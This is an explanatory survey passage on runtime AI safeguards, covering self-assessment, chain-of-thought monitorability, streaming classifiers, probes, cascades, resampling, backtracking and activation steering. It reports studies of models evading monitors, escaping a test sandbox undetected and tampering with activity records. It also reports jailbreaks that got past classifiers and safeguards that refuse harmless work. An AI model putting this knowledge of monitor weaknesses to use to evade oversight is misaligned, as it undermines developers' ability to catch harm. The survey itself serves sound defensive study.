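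Since June 2026, self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. According to AI寒武纪, a single API customer committed more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. In September, flags from self-assessment led to a group using Claude Code to automate romance and investment scams. Zhang and colleagues say the findings also helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers.

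### Shared context and shared mistakes

A model that has just held a conversation has all of the context and can use its full ability to interpret it. But O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, points out that it lacks the independence of a small moderation model, which may misunderstand a subtle request but is separate from whatever persuaded the main model to cooperate.

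The value of a second monitor depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. If two monitors each miss 22% of harmful cases and their mistakes are unrelated, about 5% of harmful cases get past both. If they miss exactly the same cases, 22% still get past both.

Self-assessment found misuse that Anthropic's other classifiers missed, so its mistakes differ from theirs, which is the strongest argument for adding it. But it may still share the mistakes Claude makes when it answers. The argument also concerns misuse by users. If the concern is that a model is acting against its developer's wishes, the model's own report is much weaker evidence, and the same problem affects any safeguard that relies on the model's judgement. O'Shei expects companies to combine self-assessment with fixed limits that the model cannot argue its way around, which seems right on this evidence.

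### Whether written reasoning remains a usable signal

A sensor can also lose information while the monitor reading it stays the same. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025) called written reasoning a "fragile" opportunity for this reason. It warned that the reasoning could become less readable if developers rely more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, or if training rewards reasoning for looking good.

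The early measurements were fairly reassuring. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study, found that most leading models were fairly but not perfectly monitorable, that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, and that reinforcement learning had not materially reduced monitorability. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models had little control over what their reasoning contained.

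*Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 AISI report that drew on interviews with 25 experts, rated models' written reasoning the most informative signal for monitoring. It concluded that current oversight methods largely worked but relied on features of today's systems that might not last, and it identified more than twenty ways in which oversight could get worse. The experts disagreed about whether future models would reason entirely in internal states that people cannot read, and about whether monitoring actions would be enough to prevent harm.

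Later that year, according to The Stack, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning, which was shorter and often left out the evidence a monitor needed. Forkast reports that a measure of how well a model can control its written reasoning rose from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% for Astra. When testers told the models to avoid detection, a monitor that read only the reasoning caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's violations but fewer than 11% of Astra's.

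These results come mostly from tests in which researchers instructed the model to evade its monitor. OpenAI states in its system card for Astra that it found no sign of reasoning hidden inside ordinary-looking text, and that Astra was less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break security and safety restrictions. Astra thus seems better behaved, but its reasoning provides less evidence for checking this.

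In December, AISI published wider results in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, where Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". One measure is how hard a problem a model can solve without writing out its reasoning. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used a broader set of tasks and found a similar range, probably 15 to 40 minutes. The same team had earlier predicted that models might pass seven minutes by 2028.

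A monitor can be expected to find evidence in the text only when the model needs to write to do the task. If a harmful plan takes ten minutes of thought, the earlier models would have had to write some of it down, but Astra might not need to.

Another AISI test used a monitor that read only actions. Researchers told models to try to escape a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what an agent can reach. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. That figure excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos refused to try, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its runs. The monitor still caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated actions. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos with its safeguards turned off.

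The causes of this are partly understood. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied two indirect measures of monitorability: what a model can do without written reasoning, and how well it can control the reasoning it writes. Models that were better at predicting text after pretraining could do more without written reasoning, and some changes in architecture had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control. The study concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. Its result on reinforcement learning does not contradict *Monitoring Monitorability*, because that paper measured how much a monitor could detect, while this one measured an ability that a model may or may not use.

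Incriminating text in a model's written reasoning is still strong evidence that something is wrong. 凤凰网科技 reports that when OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with their own activity records, their reasoning was still transparent. However, the absence of incriminating text has become weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, especially on short tasks. Written reasoning is more reliable evidence on long tasks, because even recent models have difficulty keeping specified content out of reasoning that runs to tens of thousands of words.

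UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) notes that developers typically use one advanced AI agent to monitor another. A stronger monitor can make better use of the text it reads, but it cannot recover reasoning that the model never wrote. So developers also have to work on the model being monitored. *Monitoring Monitorability* suggests using a smaller model that reasons for longer. Such a model can match a larger model's ability and be easier to monitor, though this takes more computing power.

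Training may also restore some of the lost signal. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model when its reasoning is informative about its answer, as measured by mutual information, which also appears in Touchette and Lloyd's bound. The method uses no monitor during training, so it avoids teaching the model to satisfy one. It improved monitorability in all three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models without this alteration.

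## Classifiers that watch a response while it is being written

Anthropic's nightly review of self-assessments can lead the company to close an account, but by then the user has already read the flagged replies. A streaming classifier acts earlier, scoring a response while the model is generating it, and can stop it partway through. A well-documented example is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which guard Claude models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

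### From written rules to a working classifier

The "constitution" in the name is a list of rules about content, separate from *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the model should behave. The rules in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) permit, for example, explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications, but restrict help with acquiring or purifying controlled chemicals. Without the permitted categories, the classifier refuses too many harmless requests.

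Anthropic uses the rules to create training data and does not run them in the product. A language model without safety training follows the rules to write requests in each category, along with harmful and harmless responses. Software then translates and paraphrases these examples and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks. Anthropic also adds harmless text collected from contractors. If a new threat appears, the company can change the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

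Anthropic used this data to turn two language models into classifiers. The input classifier reads the prompt, so it is feedforward. The output classifier reads the response as part of a feedback loop that takes one token to complete. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete response will be harmful, given the part written so far. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the response.

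A stop is final, so the highest estimate so far matters more than the latest one. Suppose three successive tokens produce estimates of 10%, 70% and 30%. A threshold of 60% stops the response at the second token, so the later fall to 30% has no effect. For this reason, training gradually shifts from correcting the estimate at every token to correcting the running maximum, which in this example is 10%, 70% and 70%. Using the maximum from the start can make training unstable, because each response then provides a correction at only one token.

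### The 2025 results

Anthropic's best-known results from 2025 come from two different versions of the system. The first was a prototype that 405 invited testers could attack for rewards of up to $15,000, by looking for a universal jailbreak that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. About 183 actively took part, and Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that they spent 4,720 hours (90% interval about 3,200 to 7,400). None of the jailbreaks they reported got answers to all ten questions, even at half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, which made it impractical.

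The other version used smaller classifiers, a longer list of permitted content and new thresholds, and covered only chemical weapons. In automated tests with kinds of attack not in its training data, it blocked over 95% of attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations and increased computation by 23.7%. These are good results for a practical system, but the human testers spent their thousands of hours on the prototype.

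The Decoder (2025) reported that Anthropic let people attack a public demonstration from 3 to 10 February 2025. Anthropic later wrote that participants in a bug bounty programme for the first-generation classifiers found one universal jailbreak.

Sharma and colleagues also measured how much each layer contributed, using a sample of the prototype testers' queries:

| Safeguards in place | Attacks that succeeded |
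|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| Safety training | 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The input classifier accounts for most of the improvement, and the output classifier removes three-quarters of what is left. The starting figure of 16% is low, probably because testers had reworded many questions so heavily that the answers were no longer very harmful.

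One report from the prototype test appeared to describe a universal jailbreak, but the method exploited a fault in the software around the classifier. After the output classifier had flagged a response, the user could still receive up to 128 more tokens, or roughly 100 words. The delay was in the actuator rather than the sensor, so testing the classifier alone would have missed it.

### Reading the prompt and the response together

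The output classifier in the 2025 system had no access to the prompt, so it could not identify responses that were harmful only because of the prompt. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that attackers could exploit this gap, though doing so often made the answers worse. One attack lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a test of graduate-level science from 74% to 32%. Another lowered it only to 49%, so attackers may find methods that reduce answer quality less.

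An exchange classifier scores the prompt first, then scores the response in small batches of tokens, taking the prompt into account. It needed no new training method, because the existing input classifier worked well in this role. It halved the rate at which human testers found serious weaknesses, but it took about 50% more compute to run than the earlier pair of classifiers, because a larger model processed the output.

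### Classifier cascades

A cascade reduces the computation needed by using a lightweight classifier to check every exchange and escalate only the suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which determines whether to stop the response. A false alarm from the lightweight classifier uses some extra computation but does not by itself lead to a refusal, so the designer can set its threshold low.

A cascade misses any harmful exchange that the lightweight classifier does not escalate, because the larger classifier never checks it. If the lightweight classifier escalates 98% of harmful exchanges and the larger one catches 95% of those, the cascade catches about 93%.

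In Cunningham and colleagues' first cascade, the lightweight classifier was about a third of the size of the larger one and escalated about 10% of traffic to it. The cascade, newer models and more efficient software together cut the cost to less than a fifth of the exchange classifier's. The lightweight classifier accounted for about 77% of the remaining cost because it processed all traffic. To save much more, the researchers needed a way to screen all traffic without running a separate language model.

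### Linear probes

A linear probe reuses the activations that the guarded model has already computed for each token. It multiplies each one by a weight learned in training and adds up the results:

score = w₁ × a₁ + w₂ × a₂ + … + b

The a's are the activations, the w's are the learned weights and b is a constant. A higher score means a higher estimated likelihood of harm. Cunningham and colleagues use Google's openly available Gemma 3 models to compare the computation needed for probes and separate classifiers. Probing every layer of the 27-billion-parameter version takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier takes about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

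Each training label describes a whole exchange, but the probe has to score every token. If two responses open with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to give dangerous instructions, ordinary training would push the probe's estimate for that paragraph towards 50%, because one of the two responses is labelled "harmful". Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving each token a training weight proportional to e^z, where z is the probe's score at that point. A token with a score of 3 then counts about 1,100 times as much as one with a score of −4. Training therefore barely penalises a low score on the harmless opening of a harmful response, but it heavily penalises a high score anywhere in a harmless response.

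The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers whose work was not used in training. It did almost as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. With activations from every layer, it let through about 1.4% of the attacks, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. A probe works only with the model whose activations it was trained on, so each new model needs its own.

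The probe and the separate classifier turned out to be more useful together than either was alone. Their scores were less closely correlated than those of two separate classifiers, which suggests that they make different mistakes. In the final system, the probe screens everything, and for escalated exchanges the decision rests on a weighted sum:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

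If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −4, the final score is −0.7. With a threshold of 0, the response would continue, although the probe alone would have stopped it.

### What averaging does and what it costs

A probe's score can jump on a single harmless word, and one alarm is enough to trigger escalation or, in a simpler system, end the response. A noisy probe would therefore raise many false alarms in long responses. To prevent this, Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over a window of 16 tokens during training. Engineers often smooth noisy sensors in this way.

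The invented sequence below uses a window of four tokens, scores from 0 to 100 and a threshold of 60. Token 3 is a harmless word with a high score, and the text becomes harmful at token 8.

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 10 | 10 | 90 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Average of last four | – | – | – | 30 | 30 | 30 | 10 | 27.5 | 45 | 62.5 | 80 | 80 |

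Without averaging, the system would raise a false alarm at token 3. Averaging prevents this because the isolated jump lifts the average only to 30. It also delays the alarm until token 10, two tokens after the raw score passes the threshold at token 8.

The delay grows with the window. If harmless tokens score b, harmful ones score h and the threshold is θ, the number of harmful tokens needed to raise the alarm is the first whole number above

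window × (θ − b) / (h − b)

For a window of four tokens, this is 4 × 50/70, or about 2.9, so it takes three harmful tokens to trigger the alarm. For a window of 16, it takes 12, or about nine words. That hardly matters if dangerous instructions run to several pages, but would if the harmful part were a single short line. In the researchers' tests, windows much shorter or much longer than 16 tokens let more attacks through.

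The running system uses a slightly different average, which moves a fixed fraction of the way towards each new score. This requires storing only one number, rather than all the recent scores in a window. If the fraction were a quarter and the average started at 10, the alarm in the example would come at token 12.

### The January 2026 results

Cunningham and colleagues tested four systems in turn. They counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it got the system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

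| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Test queries | Vulnerabilities per thousand queries | Production traffic refused | Compute for safeguards (first generation = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

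The clearest result is that the final system uses about a fortieth as much computation as the exchange classifier and about a twenty-ninth as much as the first generation. Its probe escalates only 5.5% of traffic, so the separate classifier rarely runs. Anthropic estimates that the system adds roughly 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.

The newer system's refusal rate was 0.05%, about a third lower than the 0.073% for the first-generation system that Cunningham and colleagues built for comparison. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, using the 0.38% rate from the 2025 study as its baseline. Cunningham and colleagues measured the 0.05% on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, in a trial where the classifiers ran without affecting users. The figure includes any requests that deserved a refusal, so the false-alarm rate must be somewhat lower.

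The evidence on vulnerabilities is encouraging but thin. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system and found one serious vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. With only one case, a standard 95% interval for the rate runs from almost zero to about 0.028 per thousand queries, which includes the first generation's 0.0187. Better evidence of progress is that the three newer systems together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, while the first generation had 13 in 695,000. But the protected model differed between tests, and Anthropic replaced half of the questions and changed the rewards before testing the cascades.

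According to a footnote about the two-stage cascade, no tester in the bounty programme found a jailbreak that got detailed answers to every question. Expert testers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the same system, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

### OpenAI's two-tier monitor

OpenAI also uses a check that takes little compute, followed by one that takes more. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's 2025 description of the first check, a fast classifier that determines whether content is related to biology. The classifier looks only for a topic, unlike Anthropic's probe, which looks for signs of harm. Recognising a topic is usually easier than recognising bad intent, so the classifier should miss fewer relevant conversations. But it also sends harmless ones, such as biology students' homework questions, to the second check.

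OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a version that covers biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. If a topic classifier flags a conversation, a reasoning model trained for safety work compares the response with a list of threat types and blocks it if the risk is high. For the two larger GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI added activation classifiers, which read the model's internal state, as Anthropic's probes do. When one detects a pattern that may precede harmful content, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check examines it. The text then either resumes or stops permanently.

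The pause is a useful actuator because a false alarm only delays a harmless user's answer for a moment instead of removing it, so the designer can use a sensitive sensor. The pause also holds back further text during the check, which limits how much harmful material gets out.

On a deliberately difficult test set, the complete monitor caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity cases. OpenAI also lists results for prompts and responses separately:

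| Subject | Caught from the prompt | Caught from the response | Caught overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

If "overall" means that either check caught the case, the two checks miss many of the same cases. Together they miss 5% of biology cases and 19% of cybersecurity cases, but they would miss only about 1% and 5% if their mistakes were unrelated. In cybersecurity, checking both the prompt and the response would catch less than one percentage point more cases than checking the response alone.

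UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing before GPT-5.6's release, often within hours. Its testers could see the monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' verdicts in real time, which ordinary attackers cannot. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix the jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to reveal similar ones.

### Safeguards on the Astra models

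OpenAI kept this design for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, with several additions. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), accounts assessed as higher risk get a model that refuses a wider range of cybersecurity requests, and the monitors use more context for those users. An account's past behaviour can therefore change how the system treats its next request. The company also warned that the safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks with no direct connection to cybersecurity.

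OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results from SecureBio, an outside organisation that tests AI systems for biological risks. With safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. These figures include refusals by both the model itself and the classifiers.

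Astra also has a monitor for misaligned behaviour by the model itself, such as moving sensitive data without permission. It reads the conversation and the agent's reasoning and actions, and can pause or end the task. It runs alongside the agent without holding up each step, so harm can occur before it intervenes, as OpenAI acknowledges. For some API requests, it can send an alert but cannot pause the conversation. The monitor also relies partly on written reasoning, which is a weaker signal in Astra than in its predecessor.

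Classifiers can hide faults in the layers beneath them. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) compared versions of the same model with different safeguards switched on. On one set of requests related to biological misuse, every version with the full production safeguards refused. An early version without the classifiers rarely refused, which showed that the model's training had left a gap. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers. Testing only the finished product would have missed the gap and left the product dependent on a single layer for those requests.

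### One response and a whole campaign

As with fixed filters, testing these systems shows only how often a particular group of testers found serious weaknesses with the time and access they had. The result applies to later attackers only if they are no more skilled, persistent or well equipped than the testers, and only while the model and its safeguards stay the same.

The rate can still be useful for judging risk. Sharma and colleagues model a dangerous project as a series of steps, each of which needs a detailed answer. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of getting all the answers for a ten-step project is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. Developers worry more about universal jailbreaks than about isolated failures because a method that works for one step will probably work for the others, so the steps are no longer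 independent.

Repeated attempts weaken the protection in a similar way. The final system's measured rate was 0.0051 serious vulnerabilities per thousand queries. If every query had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would have a 50% chance of finding one after about 137,000 queries. The attacker could then reuse it, so the rate of discovery is a poor guide to how often later requests will succeed. The classifier does not become stricter after 100,000 failed attempts. It is closed-loop over a single response but open-loop over the attacker's campaign, unless an account-level safeguard intervenes or someone updates the classifier.

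Developers try to close that longer loop by paying people to find weaknesses before attackers do. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* invites reports of universal jailbreaks in deployed models and also tests whether the company's monitoring detects them. The best universal jailbreak that OpenAI's own automated search found for GPT-5.6 succeeded on 10% of test tasks at first and on none after OpenAI changed the safeguards. That result covers only this jailbreak, and an attacker who finds a different one has little reason to report it.

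## Correcting a response by resampling, backtracking or steering

A classifier that stops a response leaves the user without an answer, even if the request was harmless and only that draft went wrong. A closed-loop measure can instead try to correct the response. The product can discard the draft and ask the model for another (resampling), the model can delete the bad part of its own draft (backtracking), or software can adjust the model's activations while it writes (steering).

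### Resampling until the monitor accepts

Suppose 1% of a model's drafts are harmful. A monitor catches 78% of the harmful drafts and flags 1% of the harmless ones, the same rates as in the earlier self-assessment example. Missed harmful drafts then make up 0.22% of all drafts, and accepted harmless ones make up 98.01%. The harmful share of what the monitor accepts is:

0.0022 / (0.0022 + 0.9801) = 0.22%

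This share stays the same however many retries the product allows, because each retry draws from the same model and is subject to the same blind spot. Retrying prevents about 177 refusals per 10,000 requests but doesn't make the responses users receive any safer.

Adding a second monitor of the same quality can reduce the harmful share of accepted drafts. If its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's, both miss only 4.84% of harmful drafts, and the harmful share of the drafts both accept falls to 0.05%. If the two monitors miss exactly the same drafts, the share stays at about 0.22%. Real pairs usually fall in between, because developers train monitors on similar data, and wording subtle enough to get past one may also get past the other. For example, OpenAI's checks on prompts and responses missed many of the same cases.

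The calculation also assumes that every request carries the same 1% risk. Suppose instead that 100 requests in 10,000 always produce harmful drafts and the rest never do. Every retry then gives a harmful draft another chance to get past the monitor:

| Policy after a flag | Harmful responses delivered, risk spread evenly | Harmful responses delivered, risk in 100 requests | Requests refused, risk in 100 requests |
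|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse at once | 22 | 22 | 177 |
| Retry once, then refuse | 22 | 39 | 62 |
| Retry until accepted | 22 | 100 | 0 |

With unlimited retries, the monitor achieves nothing in the second case. A single retry cuts refusals of harmless requests from 99 to 1, but lets through 17 more harmful responses.

An experiment on a version of Llama-3-8B suggests that real models lie between these extremes. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) found in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* that 14.4% of the model's responses to a set of harmful requests were unsafe. When they drew ten responses to each request, 66% of the requests produced at least one unsafe response. If every request had carried the same risk, the figure would have been about 79%, so some requests must have been riskier than others. A product that resamples should therefore limit the number of retries and treat repeated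 flags as evidence that the request itself is risky.

Some containment protocols for untrusted models also use resampling.

### Agreement among several models

Resampling does not always require a monitor that can recognise harm. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes a method for harms that nobody could detect by inspecting the output, such as a secret message hidden in an ordinary-looking picture. The method uses several models and assumes that s of them are safe, but it does not require knowing which ones.

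In each round, one model picked at random generates an output. Every model then calculates how likely it would have been to generate that same output, and the method accepts it with this probability:

(average of the s lowest probabilities) / (average of all the probabilities)

If no output passes after R rounds, the method gives no answer.

With three models, two of them assumed safe, the method accepts an output 90% of the time if the models give it probabilities of 0.04, 0.05 and 0.06. If an untrustworthy model gives its own output a probability of 0.6 and the other two each give it 0.0001, the method accepts it only about 0.05% of the time.

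Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of a harmful output is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models. In any one round, the chance of delivering a particular output is the average of the probabilities all the models assign to it, multiplied by the acceptance ratio. This equals the average of the s lowest probabilities, which cannot exceed the average for the s safest models. Running R rounds multiplies the chance by at most R. If two safe models each had a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful output, four rounds would give a chance of at most four in a million, even if an attacker controlled the third model. The proof holds for any set of harmful outputs, so nobody has to define harm in advance.

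The guarantee requires at least s models to be safe on the given prompt. This is more plausible for a backdoor, a hidden trigger planted in one model, than for a jailbreak that works on many models. The method needs each model's output probabilities as well as its text. The bound applies to one prompt at a time, so the risk can add up over repeated use.

The main practical obstacle is that the safe models have to give similar probabilities to the same outputs. Two good models may word a long answer so differently that the method almost never accepts one. If two safe models out of three overlap by 20%, the proven upper limit on the share of prompts left unanswered is 66% after four rounds. Bringing that limit below 10% takes 22 rounds, and the permitted risk is then 22 times that of the safe models. The method is better suited to short answers with few possible wordings, such as yes or no.

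In a small test with 30 image prompts, one of three sources hid a fictitious credit card number in its pictures. Choosing a source at random would have delivered such a picture a third of the time, but consensus sampling never delivered one, and it answered every prompt when allowed four rounds. The conditions were favourable because the two safe sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely. The hostile source was also easy to catch because it gave its own picture a probability of 1. Kalai and colleagues call the test a sanity check, and with only 30 prompts the true failure rate could be as high as 12%.

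### Models that delete their own mistakes

Zhang, Chi and colleagues added a reset token to a model's vocabulary and trained the model to produce the token when its response should be restarted. The software then gives the user only the text after the token. The earlier text stays in the model's context, where it may help the model write a safer second attempt.

The training had two stages. In the first, the researchers showed the model unsafe openings and trained it to follow them with the reset token and a safe answer, but not to produce the openings. In the second, they gave it pairs of responses in which the better one reset after an unsafe opening or carried on after a safe one. After the first stage alone, the Llama model reset on only 0.2% of the test prompts, compared with 49.9% after both.

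Across 1,033 harmful requests, unsafe responses fell from 5.3% to 1.5% for Llama-3-8B and from 10.6% to 6.1% for Gemma-2-2B. Helpfulness scores stayed about the same. The success rates of four kinds of attack on the Llama model fell from 62–85% to 3–37%, a large improvement but still far from reliable protection.

The Llama model reset on half of the prompts, but the comparison model gave unsafe answers to only about 5% of them, so many resets must have been false alarms. Resetting delayed the first useful text on these prompts by about a second and cut the output rate by 12%. Making the reset token slightly less likely removed most of this slowdown with little loss of safety. The models almost never reset on ordinary requests.

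The same safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, selected the unsafe openings for training and graded the final responses, which is one weakness of the evidence. If the classifier misses some kind of harm, the model may never learn to reset on it, and the test would not reveal the failure.

A full reset is wasteful when only one sentence in a long answer is bad. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026) trained models to name the type of violation and then give the number of tokens to delete. Software removes that many tokens from the text before it reaches the user, and the model continues from there. The product has to buffer a little text, because a user may already have read anything it has released.

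To create training examples, the researchers inserted harmful passages into good answers, so they knew exactly where each violation began and how the answer should continue. They then used reinforcement learning, with another language model as critic. The rewards were:

| What the model did | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrote a safe response without deleting anything | +1 |
| Deleted a harmful passage and continued well | +1 |
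| Deleted a harmful passage but continued badly | −0.2 |
| Deleted a harmless passage | −0.5 |
| Left a harmful passage in place | −1 |

On harmful requests from a collection of chats, attacks succeeded 1% to 2% of the time against the fully trained models, compared with 24% to 28% for the original models and 14% to 17% for models that had only the first stage of training. Scores on four tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics changed by no more than 0.3 percentage points. Replacing a critic that was about 98% accurate with one that was 82% accurate raised the success rate of attacks only to between 2% and 4%.

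Sel and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning also taught the models to avoid writing harmful text in the first place, but their results suggest that this effect was small. When they prevented a trained model from deleting anything, attacks succeeded 18% of the time, not much below the original 24%. With deletion allowed, the rate was 1%. The effect may have been small because a model received the same reward for writing and deleting a harmful passage as for never writing one.

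Backtracking is closed-loop because whether the model deletes anything depends on what it has just written. However, as in ordinary self-checking, the sensor is part of the model that made the mistake. Backtracking also works only on text that has not yet had any effect. Deleting a command that has already run does not undo it, so agents need fallback policies.

### A fixed push and a limit

Steering acts earlier, by changing the activations from which the model computes its next token. The simplest version adds the same vector, a list of numbers, to the activations at every token. This is open-loop because the change is the same whether or not the response needs correcting.

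Lu and colleagues, who used the Assistant Axis to measure persona drift, also tested a closed-loop alternative called activation capping. It measures the model's position along the axis and intervenes only if that position falls below a threshold:

new activations = old activations + max(threshold − position, 0) × axis direction

Despite its name, capping sets a minimum. The following invented example compares it with a fixed push of 4, using a threshold of 10:

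| Position before | After a fixed push | After capping |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 18 | 14 |
| 8 | 12 | 10 |
| 2 | 6 | 10 |

Steering by a fixed amount alters a model that was already behaving normally and does too little for one that has drifted far. Capping changes the model only when it has drifted, and then corrects it fully.

A model computes in successive stages called layers, and Lu and colleagues had to cap several neighbouring layers at once to get a useful effect. They capped 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. The best threshold was close to the average position of normal assistant replies, so capping probably adjusts many ordinary replies slightly as well as correcting unusual ones.

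With these settings, harmful responses to 1,100 prompts that tried to change the model's persona fell by nearly 60%. Performance did not decline on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. However, the researchers chose the settings using the same kinds of test, so the result may be somewhat optimistic. Without capping, these prompts succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time, depending on the model, so a 60% cut would still leave considerable risk, with about a quarter to a third of attempts succeeding.

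Capping depends on a correctly calibrated threshold. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, measured the normal position of Qwen3-32B in 31 languages. In every language except English, it was below the threshold that Lu and colleagues had calibrated in English, generally by more in languages with less text online. The cap would therefore alter ordinary replies in those 30 languages. Yoo and colleagues did not test how this would affect the quality of the replies.

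The direction of the axis transferred between languages better than the threshold did. The direction still varied, and the Swahili axis had a similarity of only 0.38 to the English one, where 1 means identical. But strong steering along the English axis reduced harmful answers about as much as steering along each language's own axis. Averaged over nine languages, the share of harmful answers fell from 51% to 23%. A developer might therefore be able to reuse the direction but would need to set a separate threshold for each language.

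### Feedback from one layer to the next

A change at one layer affects everything later layers compute. Some researchers therefore treat the layers as time steps in a control problem, where a correction at one step must account for its effects on the next.

To find a steering vector, researchers usually record a model's activations on two sets of prompts, such as toxic and harmless ones, and take the difference between the two averages at each layer. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) shows that adding a multiple of this difference resembles proportional control, which corrects a fixed share of the current error. Like the controller in the earlier drift example, this kind of steering leaves some error uncorrected when a disturbance persists.

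Their method, PID steering, adds two terms:

correction = P × error + I × sum of earlier errors + D × change in error

The sum removes the part of the offset that steering can affect. It can also make the correction overshoot, and the third term reduces this overshoot. Nguyen and colleagues prove that errors stay bounded under the first two terms if q + M × I is less than 1, where q is an upper bound on how much of an error carries over from one layer to the next under proportional control, and M is an upper bound on how much any layer amplifies a change. If q is 0.6 and M is 1.5, I must be below about 0.27.

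In tests on 1,000 prompts, PID steering cut toxic responses from 4.17% to 0.51% for Gemma2-2B and from 5.80% to 0.72% for Llama3-8B. The best earlier methods reached 0.68% and 1.21%, respectively, so PID steering's advantage over them is not much larger than the variation between runs.

PID steering uses feedback to compute its steering vectors, but not when it applies them. The errors in its formula are averages over training prompts, so every later prompt receives the same corrections. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) therefore calls it effectively open-loop. The controller proposed in that paper measures the activations of the current response at every layer.

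### The linear-quadratic regulator

The controller designed by Skifstad and colleagues needs a prediction of how each layer will pass on a correction. A layer is a complicated function, but over a small enough range it behaves almost like a straight line:

deviation at next layer ≈ A × deviation at this layer + correction

The deviation is the difference from a reference set of activations, and A is a table of slopes that the researchers calculate from the model's weights. The controller would have to recalculate these slopes constantly if they changed completely with each prompt. In Gemma-2-2B, the researchers compared the slopes for 50 prompts at each layer, using a similarity score from 0 to 1. Scores reached about 0.8 in early and late layers but only around 0.5 in the middle layers, even for related prompts. The researchers judged the slopes similar enough to calculate once and reuse.

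The method for choosing corrections is the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard tool of control engineering since 1960. It minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the squared size of the correction. In the simplest case, a correction u reduces an error e to e − u, and the controller minimises:

(e − u)² + r × u²

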